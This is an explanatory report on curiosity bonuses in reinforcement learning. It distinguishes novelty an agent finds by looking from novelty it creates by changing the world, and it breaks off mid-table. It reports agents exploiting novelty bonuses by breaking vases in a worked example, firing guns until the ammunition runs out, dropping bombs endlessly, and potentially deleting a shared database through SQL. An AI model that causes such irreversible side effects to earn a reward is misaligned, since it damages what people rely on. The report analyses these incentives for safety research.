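# Observation-seeking and world-altering novelty in curious agents

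## Two ways to find something new: looking and changing

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. "Curiosity" usually means a reward for meeting something new. Agents need such a reward because many tasks give rewards only rarely. A robot that earns a point only when it finds a key may wander for a long time before its first point, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, trace the remedy back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that agents should visit states they find hard to predict. Researchers have since rewarded agents for rarity, surprise, learning and several other proxies for newness.

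An agent can find something new in two ways. It can look at what is already there, for example by walking around a corner or reading a label, or it can change the world into a state it has not encountered before. A novelty bonus may well reward both equally, since a smashed vase is at least as new to the agent as an unread label. People who want the agent to leave its surroundings in order will not value the two equally.

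### The agent, its reward and its bonus

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the standard vocabulary. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. At each step the agent chooses an *action*. The current state and the action alone determine the probability of each possible next state and the *reward*, a number the agent receives. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less.

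Often the agent cannot see the full state. Instead, it receives an *observation*, a signal whose probability depends on the action and the resulting state, and it has to infer the state from everything it has observed so far. Kaelbling and colleagues represent the result of this inference as a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in.

Curiosity enters through the reward. In the form that *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) gives, the agent maximises a sum:

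total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic bonus

The task reward, often called "extrinsic reward" in the literature, comes from the environment. The *intrinsic bonus* is what the agent receives for novelty, surprise or learning, and the weight β sets the balance between the two. An agent with β at zero ignores novelty, while one with a very large β may neglect the task as long as it can find anything new. Unlike the task reward, the bonus normally depends on the agent's history, so a second visit to the same place earns a smaller bonus than the first.

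*Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, describes the main candidates for a curiosity reward. A novelty reward is higher the less often the agent has visited a state. A surprise reward is higher the less the agent expected a transition. An information-gain reward is higher the more the agent revises its model of the world. None of these descriptions distinguishes between finding something new and causing it. For example, a transition can be unlikely because the agent came upon something odd or because it did something odd.

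That omission matters because of side effects. A *side effect* is a change to the world that the task did not call for. If a robot's task is to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route, knocking the vase over does not reduce the robot's reward, because the task reward has no term for vases. The designer could add one, but would then need another for everything else in the room that the robot might damage or disturb. An *impact penalty* is meant to avoid the need for such a list. The designer subtracts a general penalty from the reward for the agent's effect on the world, which many versions measure against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If the reward also includes a bonus for novelty, whether the bonus and the penalty conflict depends on how the agent finds novelty.

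### The agent part and the world part

To separate looking from changing, write the full state as a pair, s = (x, w). The *agent part* x holds the agent's own position and the setting of its sensors. The *world part* w holds everything else: the furniture, the objects, the doors, the other people in the building. What the agent observes depends on both. Leaving chance aside, one can write

o = O(x, w)

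An observation can therefore be new because x has changed, as when the agent walks to a window, or because w has changed, as when the agent breaks the window.

*Observation-seeking novelty* is a new observation, or new information, that the agent gains while the world part stays the same. *World-altering novelty* is novelty that exists only because the agent changed the world part.

These definitions need a counterfactual test to account for changes the agent made earlier. Let w₀ be the world part as the agent found it. A new observation is observation-seeking novelty if it would still be available with the world part reset to w₀ and the agent left where it stands. Otherwise, it is world-altering novelty. Suppose the agent opens a drawer, crosses the room and looks back. Only x changed during the walk, but the view of the open drawer is world-altering novelty because resetting the world part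 would shut the drawer. If the agent instead knocks over a vase and then reads a label on the opposite wall, the reading is still observation-seeking novelty, because the label would read the same with the vase back on its stand.

Some worlds also change on their own. An agent that watches the hands of a clock is only looking, because the hands move without its help. In such a world, the right comparison is with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, known in the literature on impact penalties as the inaction baseline.

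Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which looking and changing are entirely separate actions. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. It can open a door, for a reward of +10 or −100, or listen, for a reward of −1. Listening correctly indicates which door hides the tiger with probability 0.85, and it doesn't change the state of the world. From even odds, one growl on the left raises the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, and a second growl on the same side raises it to about 0.97. Opening a door resets the problem, with the tiger behind a random door, and what the agent hears at that moment carries no information. Listening is worthwhile even without a curiosity bonus, because opening a door at random has an expected value of −45.

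Kaelbling and colleagues deliberately draw no line in their framework between actions that change the world and actions that gain information because, they argue, every action in general does both. For example, a robot that stops to ask a question also arrives later, and one that crashes into a wall also learns that it was in a dead end. A planner therefore has good reason to weigh both effects of an action together. This is compatible with the split between x and w, which classifies novelty rather than actions, so a single action can yield some novelty of each kind.

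Some world-altering novelty comes from *reversible change*. A change is reversible if the agent has some course of action that returns the world part to what it was. Opening a drawer is reversible, but breaking a vase is not. The two can look alike to a curious agent when they happen, since each produces an observation that w₀ could not have produced, but they differ in what remains possible afterwards. Reversible change also makes comparisons with w₀ ambiguous. An agent that opens a drawer and shuts it again has altered the world twice if one compares step by step, but not at all if one compares only the beginning with the end. The agent keeps what it learnt in between, even though the drawer is shut again.

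### Untouched under which description?

Applying the phrase "stays as it was" in the definitions requires first deciding which facts belong to w. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) use a Rubik's cube to explain how an agent can act in order to see. Turning the whole cube in the hand exposes a hidden face without changing the puzzle, whereas turning a single face changes it. This holds if w records only where the coloured pieces sit relative to one another. If w also records which way the cube faces in the room, both turns change w.

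The same issue arises in running systems. *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) presents Iris, a system that carries out machine-learning research, and divides its actions into interventional and epistemic ones. Interventional actions construct or modify candidate solutions and evaluate them. Epistemic actions, such as exploratory data analysis or a check on whether the validation scores are reliable, produce evidence without modifying the solution that Iris currently retains. The world part is in effect one artefact here, the retained solution. An analysis that filled a disk with temporary files would therefore still count as epistemic, which is reasonable if only the solution matters but less so if other people use the disk.

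Numerical encodings make the choice of how to measure change harder to notice. Parisi and colleagues built a bonus that rewards rare changes to the environment, roughly the reverse of an impact penalty, so they needed a measure of change. In a small grid world with a key and a door, the observation was a table of numbers representing the contents of each cell, with 5 for the key and 10 for the agent. When they measured change by the size of the numerical difference between two observations, walking earned a larger bonus than picking up the key because the agent had the larger number. Yet Parisi and colleagues class moving around and bumping into walls as no change at all. An impact penalty that used the same raw measure would wrongly penalize the agent for walking.

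A description can also leave out w. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared several curiosity rewards in a grid of walls, slippery ice and fatal lava. The state of their simpler agent consists of two coordinates and a facing direction, and the agent can only step forward or turn left or right. Gruaz and colleagues likewise use states for locations and transitions for movements between them. These states have an agent part but no world part, so all novelty in them is necessarily observation-seeking. The simulations do show how a bonus moves an agent around a map. Mantiuk and colleagues found, for instance, that their information-gain agent discovered the most but also kept slipping off the ice into the lava. But the simulations cannot show whether a bonus favours looking over changing, because the agents had nothing to change.

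A description of the world that is too coarse hides damage. If it is too fine, every look counts as a change, because every step displaces air and wears the floor. Whether asking a person a question counts as a change also depends on the description. Liu and colleagues list a clarifying question among the ways to obtain missing evidence, but they also warn that probing another agent may alter the behaviour under study. If w includes what other people know and how they have spent their morning, the question is a change, and probably an irreversible one. No level of detail is neutral, so someone has to choose the facts that matter. "Untouched" then means that none of those facts differs from what it would otherwise have been.

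### Acting on the world in order to learn

The best-known study of actions taken to gain knowledge is a cognitive science paper, *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994). It recorded the keystrokes of people playing Tetris, in which shapes fall down a board and the player turns and shifts them to fill complete rows. If players turned a piece only to place it, a piece with four distinct orientations would need 1.5 turns on average. Players turned their pieces more than placing them would require, and they sometimes began within 100 milliseconds of a piece's appearance, before it was fully in view and before they could have decided where to put it.

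Kirsh and Maglio explain the early turns as a way to find out which shape is arriving. A piece enters from the top edge a row at a time, and turning it exposes its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting would. Players turned a half-hidden piece more often when its visible part and column fit more than one shape. They did not turn it more often when the column alone was enough to identify the shape, even though no player reported noticing that different shapes start in different columns.

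In about 1% of drops, the player first ran the piece sideways to the wall and back, apparently to count the columns before letting go. This detour takes time and does not itself help place the piece. Players made it more often when the piece had further to fall, which is when they are most likely to misjudge the column. Intermediate players dropped pieces from an average height of about 13 squares, but from about 19 when they had run to the wall first.

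Kirsh and Maglio drew their distinction from such cases. A *pragmatic action* is one whose primary function is to bring the agent closer to its physical goal. An *epistemic action* is a physical action whose primary function is to improve cognition, by reducing the memory a mental computation needs, the number of steps it takes or its chance of error. Their claim that turning a piece by hand is much faster than turning it mentally (as little as 100 milliseconds against an estimated 800 to 1,200) rests on a pilot study with only three players. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland later concluded, in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, that the extra turns help players more than they hinder them.

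The distinction between epistemic and pragmatic actions differs from the one between looking and changing. Kirsh and Maglio classify actions by their purpose, while the split between x and w classifies novelty by what had to happen to the world. They observe that a novice chess player often finds it helpful to physically move a piece while thinking about the consequences, whereas a slightly more advanced player may leave the pieces where they are and move to a new vantage point. Both players act in order to think better, but only the novice changes w.

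| Purpose of the action | World part stays as it was | World part changes |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | A chess player walks round the table to see the board from the other side | A Tetris player turns a piece to expose its hidden squares |
| Pragmatic | A delivery robot rolls to the spot where its task pays | A Tetris player drops a piece into a gap |

The Tetris turn is the mixed case because the player seeks information and gets it by altering the state of the game. If the piece were put back as it was, the hidden squares would be hidden again, so the early view is reversible world-altering novelty by the counterfactual test. Moving the piece to the wall and back is also reversible, and the player does reverse it. Kirsh and Maglio note that such a sequence can significantly change what the player knows while returning the physical world to its starting point. They conclude that a planner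 should work with states that pair a physical part with an informational one, since otherwise the sequence appears to change nothing.

Even this conclusion depends on how we describe the game. It rests on treating the falling piece as part of the game, as Kirsh and Maglio do. We could equally treat that piece as a kind of hand, include it in x, and reserve w for the pieces that have already landed. Rotating the piece would then be no more of an intervention than tilting one's head. The same question arises for a cup in a robot's gripper, and the sensible answer probably depends on whether anyone cares what happens to the cup.

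For work on side effects, it is more useful to classify actions by what they do to the world than by their purpose. A vase that an agent breaks to see what is inside is as broken as one it breaks by accident. Purpose is also hard to establish from outside. Kirsh and Maglio concede that a single turn can serve both functions at once, which often makes it hard to prove that a player acted for epistemic reasons. Liu and colleagues, who apply the idea to agents that run on large language models, write that purpose is "not visible in an action's surface form". They propose logging, for each action, the decision it was meant to inform, the evidence before and after, and the change in evidence that the agent expected.

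Their own classification shows how much an agent may change the world for a good epistemic purpose. They list three modes of epistemic action: acquiring missing evidence, transforming evidence into a more useful form, and probing a system to make it respond. Reading another web page is acquisition and, under most descriptions, leaves w unchanged, but probing usually changes it. In one of their examples, an agent finds out whether an unknown material conducts electricity by building a circuit with it. The material's conductivity was already a fact, but the agent couldn't observe it until the circuit was built. Information that an agent can get only by experiment is world-altering novelty, even when the experiment is careful and worth doing.

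### The example room

The example room is this report's own illustration, small enough that a reader can work out every bonus and penalty by hand. The agent always stands in one of ten floor cells. The room also contains a drawer that opens and closes, four vases that stay broken once broken, and a dial on the wall.

The dial has a fixed reading, initially equally likely to be any of eight values, and the agent can read it from only one cell. From every cell, the agent can see its own position, whether the drawer is open and which vases are whole. It can step to a neighbouring cell, open or shut the drawer, knock over a vase or do nothing. It can visit all ten cells, including the one with the dial, without disturbing anything. The drawer starts shut and all four vases start whole, and nothing in the room moves unless the agent moves it.

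The agent part x is the cell, with ten possible values. The world part w consists of the drawer, the vases and the dial. The drawer has two positions. The description records only whether each vase is whole or broken, not how the shards lie, so the four vases have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible conditions. The dial's reading never changes, so it adds no states. The room therefore has 10 × 2 × 16 = 320 states.

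| World part | Number of states | How the agent gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer shut, all vases whole | 10 | By walking |
| Drawer open, all vases whole | 10 | By opening the drawer, which it can shut again |
| At least one vase broken, drawer open or shut | 300 | By breaking something for good |

Of the 320 states, 20 have every vase whole, and in 10 of those the room is exactly as the agent found it. An agent that only walks and looks will therefore see just those 10 states, or about 3%. An agent can reach the other 310 only by altering something, and 300 of them have at least one broken vase.

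The dial is the exception to this lopsided count. Before reading it, the agent cannot tell which of eight possible rooms it is in, each with the same 320 states. One visit to the right cell rules out seven of the eight rooms, but it brings the agent to just one of the 320 states and leaves the world part unchanged.

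## Count-based bonuses: the payment depends on what is counted

A count-based bonus is the most literal way to reward novelty. A program counts how often the agent has encountered each thing and gives a larger reward for the rarer ones. In the example room, the program could keep 320 counts or only ten, depending on what the designer chooses to count. That choice determines whether the agent gets a bonus for breaking a vase.

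### The bonus step by step

The usual formula is

bonus = β / √N

where N is the number of times the agent has met the item, including the current meeting, and β is the weight. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, apply it in a loop. The agent acts for a while, and the program records the states it passes through and raises their counts. It then adds β/√N to the task reward at each step and adjusts the policy to earn more of the total.

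An agent receives β the first time it visits a state, β/2 the fourth time and β/10 the hundredth time. The bonus never reaches zero, but an agent that spent 100 steps in one state would receive 18.6β in total, compared with 100β if every step led to a new state.

The square root comes from statistics. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that an agent's uncertainty about what an action does in a given state shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of times it has tried that action there. The classical theory therefore uses counts of state-action pairs. Tang and colleagues count states alone and found no significant gain from counting pairs.

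The agent receives the bonus only after it reaches a new state. Tang and colleagues note that it must first find new states by undirected trial and error, since the bonus cannot guide it to a state it has never visited. This order matters when a change is irreversible. The agent probably breaks the first vase by accident, and the resulting bonus makes it more likely to break another.

### Counting when nothing repeats

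Exact counts are of little use to an agent with a camera, because almost every image differs in some detail from all earlier ones. Researchers have found several ways to count similar images together.

Bellemare and colleagues derive a *pseudo-count* from a density model, a program that assigns each image a probability based on the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image just before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model were a plain tally, ρ would equal N̂/n̂, the image's count over the total count, and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving these two equations gives

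N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.012, the pseudo-count is 4.94, so the image counts as one the agent has seen about five times, even if that exact image has never appeared before. A larger rise would mean a less familiar image and a lower count. Bellemare and colleagues set the bonus at β/√(N̂ + 0.01) with β = 0.05, so an image with a pseudo-count of zero earned 0.5. One requirement of the method, according to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), is that the density model must learn more slowly over time.

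Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on Freeway, a video game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count was almost zero when the chicken first reached the far side, and it then grew roughly in line with the true count, even though the cars were in different places each time. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards and rooms containing traps, their agent learnt to move consistently through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

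Tang and colleagues instead use *hashing*, which gives each state a short code and counts the codes. Their simplest version multiplies the numbers that describe a state by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, so similar states tend to share a code. Longer codes distinguish states more finely. In the game Frostbite, the average score was 3,326 with 16-bit codes, 4,683 with 256-bit codes and 1,117 with 512-bit codes. The 512-bit codes picked up trivial details of the image, so every state counted as new.

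*Random network distillation* (RND), described in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), computes a bonus without keeping counts. It passes each observation to two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output, and its error is the bonus. The error tends to be small for observations like those in the training data and large for unfamiliar ones.

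To check that the error tracks frequency, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on pictures of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the lower its error on new ones. RND is therefore a loose approximation of a count. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, object that it has no theoretical guarantee about how the bonus should decay. A later variant, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), draws the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

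### The same tally for looking and changing

None of these methods records how a state came about. N is 1 both for a view the agent reached by walking and for one it created by breaking something. Whether breaking something earns a bonus therefore depends on which variables are counted.

Tang and colleagues show how much this choice matters in a case study of Montezuma's Revenge. They wrote a code by hand from the game's memory that included the agent's position, the room number, whether certain deadly beams were on, and an entry for the doors, skull and key in the first room. With this code, the agent scored 5,661 on average. When they added the positions of enemies in the first two rooms, the score fell to 1,672, because the agent could collect bonuses by watching the enemies from a distance instead of entering other rooms. With random numbers in place of the enemy positions, the agent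 scored 3,112. The random numbers were probably less harmful because they were equally available everywhere and gave the agent no reason to stay near the enemies.

Watching enemies is observation-seeking because they move without the agent's help, but taking a key or opening a door is not. The better code included an entry for those actions too. That code suits a designer who wants a high score, because the agent must open doors to finish the level, but it would be a poor choice for a designer who wanted the doors left shut.

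In RND, the networks receive the whole observation and determine what counts as novel. In one episode that Burda and colleagues plotted, the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object, and the largest spike came when it first interacted with a torch. Once agents had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which would mean that a bonus for rarity can also reward risk.

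### Three tallies for the example room

Suppose the designer of the example room counts full states. Broken vases stay broken, so in one life without resets the agent can pass through at most five vase conditions, from none broken to all four. With ten cells and two drawer positions, each condition has 20 states. The agent can therefore visit at most 100 of the 320 states, 80 of those only after breaking a vase.

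| What the agent does for 100 steps | States visited | Largest possible bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1 | 18.6β |
| Only walks | 10 | 50.2β |
| Walks and uses the drawer | 20 | 64.6β |
| Also breaks all four vases, one at a time | 100 | 100β |

The totals assume that the agent divides its steps evenly among the states, which the layout of the room may not allow. Even so, the most destructive agent can earn about twice as much as the one that only walks. The incentive to break things also grows with time. After four rounds of the ten cells, a fifth round earns 4.5β. If the agent breaks a vase first, the fifth round earns 10β, as the first did, because each cell is now part of a state that the agent has never visited.

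If the designer counts only positions, the tally has ten entries. Breaking a vase leaves the agent in the same cell, so the agent gets the same bonus as it would for doing nothing. Its highest possible total over 100 steps is 50.2β, whatever happens to the vases.

This protection disappears if the designer counts pairs of positions and actions, as the classical theory would suggest, because knocking over a vase is then an untried action and earns a full β the first time. The protection also depends on the agent being able to reach every cell without disturbing anything. If a vase blocked the way to the tenth cell, the agent would earn β by breaking the vase to reach it, and the view from that cell would still pass the counterfactual test for observation-seeking novelty.

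Counting the agent's views includes the vases again. Each of the 320 states looks different, so the totals are the same as for full states. A camera would also show how the shards lie, which the room's description ignores. One broken vase would then provide ten new images, one from each cell. If someone restored the room and the agent broke the same vase again, the shards might fall differently and provide ten more. A coarse hash could group these images together, but it might also group images of a broken vase with images of a whole one.

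The dial earns nothing special under any of these tallies. Its cell is worth β on the first visit, like any other cell.

### Lifetime counts and episodic counts

Training usually consists of many episodes, each starting from a fresh copy of the world. A *lifetime count* carries over between episodes, while an *episodic count* resets to zero at the start of each one. Seurin, Strub and colleagues use an episodic count as part of their bonus in *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter*. They point out that lifetime count bonuses decay across episodes, and that counting methods in general encourage an exhaustive search of the state space.

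In the example room, an exhaustive search means breaking the vases in every combination. Six combinations have exactly two broken vases, and an episode can pass through only one of the six, so the agent needs at least six episodes to visit all 320 states. Under a lifetime count, the bonus eventually fades in every state, but it fades first in the tidy states because every episode begins among them. For a while, only the states with broken vases still earn the full β. Under an episodic count, the incentive never fades, because up to 80β is available after the first breakage in every episode.

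Most of the evidence on whether episodic or lifetime counts lead to better exploration comes from game worlds. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) cites one study in which episodic bonuses mattered more than lifetime ones when a program generated a new world for each episode. It cites another in which episodic bonuses were better when the worlds shared little structure, and lifetime bonuses were effective when they shared more.

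Burda and colleagues also had to decide whether the agent should value future bonuses that lie beyond a "game over". Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms when they valued those bonuses. Burda and colleagues argue that an agent whose future bonuses stop at game over may become too averse to risk, since losing only means replaying familiar parts of the game. This makes sense in a simulator that resets perfectly, but not in a real room, where a vase the agent breaks stays broken.

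### Observations and positions in MiniGrid

Kayal and colleagues compared four bonuses in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with walls, keys and doors. State Count gives a bonus of 1/√N. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards prediction errors, maximum entropy rewards varied choices of action, and DIAYN (short for "Diversity is all you need") rewards skills that lead to distinguishable states. They added each bonus to the same learning algorithm, PPO, and also ran PPO without a bonus as a baseline. Each combination of method and world had 40 million frames of training and five runs. DIAYN trained on its bonus alone for the first 25 million frames and on the task for the rest.

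The agent sees a patch of seven by seven cells, and State Count tallies these patches rather than full states. Many positions in a large empty room therefore look the same and share a count. When the agent received colour images instead of symbols, Kayal and colleagues counted hash codes.

The table gives the average number of frames an agent with symbolic observations took to find the task reward. In DoorKey the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In FourRooms it only has to find the goal.

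| Method | DoorKey, first reward | DoorKey, third reward | FourRooms, first reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1,242,342 | 3,186,537 | 25,222 |
| State Count | 496,486 | 783,075 | 15,465 |
| ICM | 1,089,286 | 1,683,612 | 89,433 |
| Maximum entropy | 594,649 | 3,300,668 | 2,479,424 |
| DIAYN, bonus only | never | never | 2,089 |
| DIAYN, then task reward | 2,087,398 | 2,516,739 | 29,238 |

Results vary widely around these averages. The standard deviation of State Count's time to first reward in DoorKey, for example, is 550,012 frames, which is larger than the average. But State Count had the highest final return in DoorKey, so its advantage there does not depend only on how soon it found the first reward.

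The advantage disappeared with images. In a smaller version of DoorKey, the agent that counted hash codes needed 93,494 frames to find its first reward, while an agent with no bonus needed 31,430. Kayal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of extracting meaningful features from pixels. Their codes were also only 16 bits long, which Tang and colleagues had found too short to separate states that differ in meaning.

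Kayal and colleagues measured observation coverage, which is the number of different observations the agent has encountered relative to the best method, and position coverage, which is the share of reachable cells it has visited. With symbolic observations, State Count raised both quickly and spread its visits most evenly. After training on the task, DIAYN ended with the highest coverage on both measures in three of the four worlds, but its return was generally the worst.

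Neither measure isolates changes to the world. Observation coverage can rise when the agent turns around or when it opens a door. Position coverage comes closer to measuring looking alone, but in DoorKey the agent must take the key and unlock the door before it can enter the second room, so high position coverage in that environment is evidence that the agent changed something.

### When the agent counts text

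Since 2025, researchers have also used count bonuses to train large language models, counting text that the model has generated. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts prompt-response pairs. The model writes new responses, people or another AI system judge which are better, and training favours the preferred responses and those with a low count. The bonus is 1/√(N + λ), where the constant λ keeps it finite when the count N is zero. *CDE* (2025) hashes the model's internal representation of a prompt and its response, and adds β/√N to the task reward, where N is the count for the resulting code.

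Zhang and colleagues count at the level of single tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. A state is the whole sequence so far. Because exact sequences rarely recur, the researchers estimate the count with simulated coin flips. Each visit to a state is paired with a random list of +1s and −1s, and a network learns to predict the list. Its best prediction is the average of all the lists for that state. After one visit, each entry in the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After n visits, the positive and negative values partly cancel, and the expected square is 1/n. The squared entries of the network's output therefore estimate the inverse of the count.

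They then sum these values along a response and take the square root of the total. For 100 tokens with a value of 1 each, this gives a bonus of 10, whereas a separate bonus at every token would add up to 100 and could reward length for its own sake. They also restrict the bonus to runs of adjacent high-value tokens and exclude program code from it when the task is mathematics without tools.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) calls counting simple but unsuited to large decision spaces, and instead uses an "elliptic" bonus computed from the model's hidden states. Bai and colleagues also start from a bonus of this kind, but use a result that reduces it to the count-based bonus 1/√(N + λ) when every prompt-response pair has its own dimension.

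Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to self-contained tasks such as mathematics, where there is no external world and each new token only extends the text. An unusual proof may be wrong or waste computing time, but it damages nothing outside the text. In this respect the setting resembles the grid worlds whose states contain only the agent's position.

The comparison fails once another program acts on the text. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on writing SQL, a language for querying databases. A query that reads a table and a query that deletes it are both strings of tokens, so a count of the text alone gives them the same bonus when they are equally rare. But if a system runs them on a database that people use, only the deletion changes the world part.

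## Prediction-error bonuses: paid for whatever the model gets wrong

A program can also measure novelty without counting visits, by predicting what will happen next and checking how wrong the prediction was. A *prediction-error bonus* rewards an agent most where its predictions are worst. Predictions are often bad in places the agent has rarely visited, but they are also bad for anything random, such as the way a vase shatters.

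### The forward model and its error

The program that makes the predictions is a *forward model*. It takes the current observation and the agent's next action, and outputs a prediction of the next observation. Once the agent has acted, it receives

bonus = ‖predicted − actual‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the prediction and those in the real observation. The forward model then trains on the same transition, so its error there tends to shrink. The agent keeps moving towards whatever the model still predicts badly.

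*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, separate from the RND paper) defines the bonus more generally as *surprisal*, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. In base 2, an outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Squared error is the special case for a model whose predictions are bell curves of a fixed width.

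They trained agents in 54 simulated environments with this bonus and no task reward. In several of them, the agents created much of the novelty themselves. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated with each hit and so stays hard to predict. In a juggling simulation with one paddle and two balls, the agent learnt to strike the balls. Both are cases of world-altering novelty. The Breakout agent also avoided losing all its lives, which would have restored the full wall, a sight it had seen so often that it earned little bonus.

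### Features that the agent's actions can affect

Rewarding an agent for errors in predicting every pixel of an image works badly. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves have no effect on it. Pathak and colleagues argue that a curious agent should attend only to things it can control or that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

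Their *intrinsic curiosity module* (ICM) is designed to learn this division from experience. One network converts each state s into a shorter list of numbers, its features φ(s). An *inverse model* takes the features of two successive states, φ(s) and φ(s′), and predicts which action the agent took between them. Training for this prediction favors features that help identify the action over irrelevant details such as leaves moving in the breeze. A forward model then predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action, and the bonus is proportional to the squared error of that prediction.

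Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a 3D maze after replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The ICM agent still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

In principle, ICM should tilt the bonus towards objects the agent can move. To identify actions in the example room, the inverse model needs features that encode the agent's cell, whether the drawer is open and which vases are whole. It doesn't need the reading on the dial, because no action changes it. An ideal ICM agent would therefore earn no bonus for the reading, the one piece of information in the room that it can gain only by looking. Burda and colleagues warn that such features may omit important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

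But the features may still include irrelevant things. Pathak and colleagues argue only that the network has no incentive to encode them, and nothing forces it to discard them. A tilt toward world-altering novelty is also hard to find in experiments. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, found that a trained ICM agent received about the same bonus for walking or turning as for opening a door. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, found that ICM agents in mazes where they could only move and turn tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures, perhaps because the view changes most from one step to the next at close range. These agents were seeking novel observations, even though the features came from a model of their actions.

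An agent may also neglect a movable object because its forward model has barely trained on it. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, let an agent explore an empty arena for 500,000 steps and then added a ball. The agent took ten times longer to touch the ball than when the ball was there from the start. Its bonus came from disagreement between several models, so the result may not apply to ICM. Kauvar and colleagues traced the delay to training that drew evenly on all past experience, most of it from before the ball appeared. When training replayed unfamiliar experiences more often, interaction with the ball improved more than sixfold.

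### Noise to watch, noise to switch on and noise from breakage

If an outcome is truly random, training cannot reduce the prediction error to zero. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the expected bonus equals the *entropy* of the transition, which is its average surprisal. The agent will then seek out the most random transitions. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing unpredictable images and never leaves. A deterministic world can cause the same problem if the model is too simple or the agent sees too little of the world.

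For side effects, it matters where the noise comes from. The agent only watches some noise, such as the leaves or the white noise in the maze. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) built a maze with blocks that drifted at random. A prediction-error agent called BYOL-Explore rarely got past the first two of four checkpoints because it kept watching the blocks. Watching wastes time but doesn't alter the world, so the novelty is observation-seeking.

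In other cases, the agent switches the noise on. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with features from either an inverse model or a random network, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. An inverse model offers little protection here because it has to compare the screen before and after to detect that the agent changed the channel, so its features must encode the screen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) also describes the remote control as a weakness of inverse-dynamics features.

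Raileanu and Rocktäschel ran a smaller version of this test in MiniGrid, with a ball instead of a television. Whenever the agent chose a particular action, the ball changed to a random colour. ICM's performance fell because the agent could keep earning a bonus for failing to predict the next colour. An agent with a count-based bonus also needed more training, probably because each new colour turned familiar views into rare ones. With a limited set of colours, though, the count-based bonus should eventually fade as the counts rise, while ICM's should persist because the next colour never becomes easier to predict.

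Savinov and colleagues found the same problem without designing an environment to provoke it. The standard actions in their mazes included firing a gun, and the ICM agent learnt to collect bonuses by firing until it ran out of ammunition.

Changing a channel or a ball's colour is world-altering if the description of the world includes the screen or the ball, but the agent can usually reverse the change by trying again until the old picture or colour returns, whereas random breakage is irreversible. In the game Bank Heist, where the player robs banks and drops bombs, Jarrett and colleagues explain that a prediction-error agent would endlessly drop bombs and enter and leave mazes, because it cannot predict where bombs will explode or new banks will appear. An agent that earns its bonus by breaking vases needs a supply of unbroken ones, since each vase breaks only once, while an agent that changes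 channels can keep using the same screen.

### Surprise in bits in the example room

Suppose the agent can now see how the shards of a broken vase lie, which the room's description has so far left out. The shards fall in one of 16 equally likely patterns and stay that way. The agent's bonus is β times its surprisal in bits. Its model initially assigns equal probability to all eight dial readings, and a probability of 1/2 each to the drawer opening when used and a vase breaking when pushed.

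| Event | Surprisal the first time | Surprisal once the model has learnt all it can |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the dial | 3 bits | 0 |
| Opening the drawer | 1 bit | 0 |
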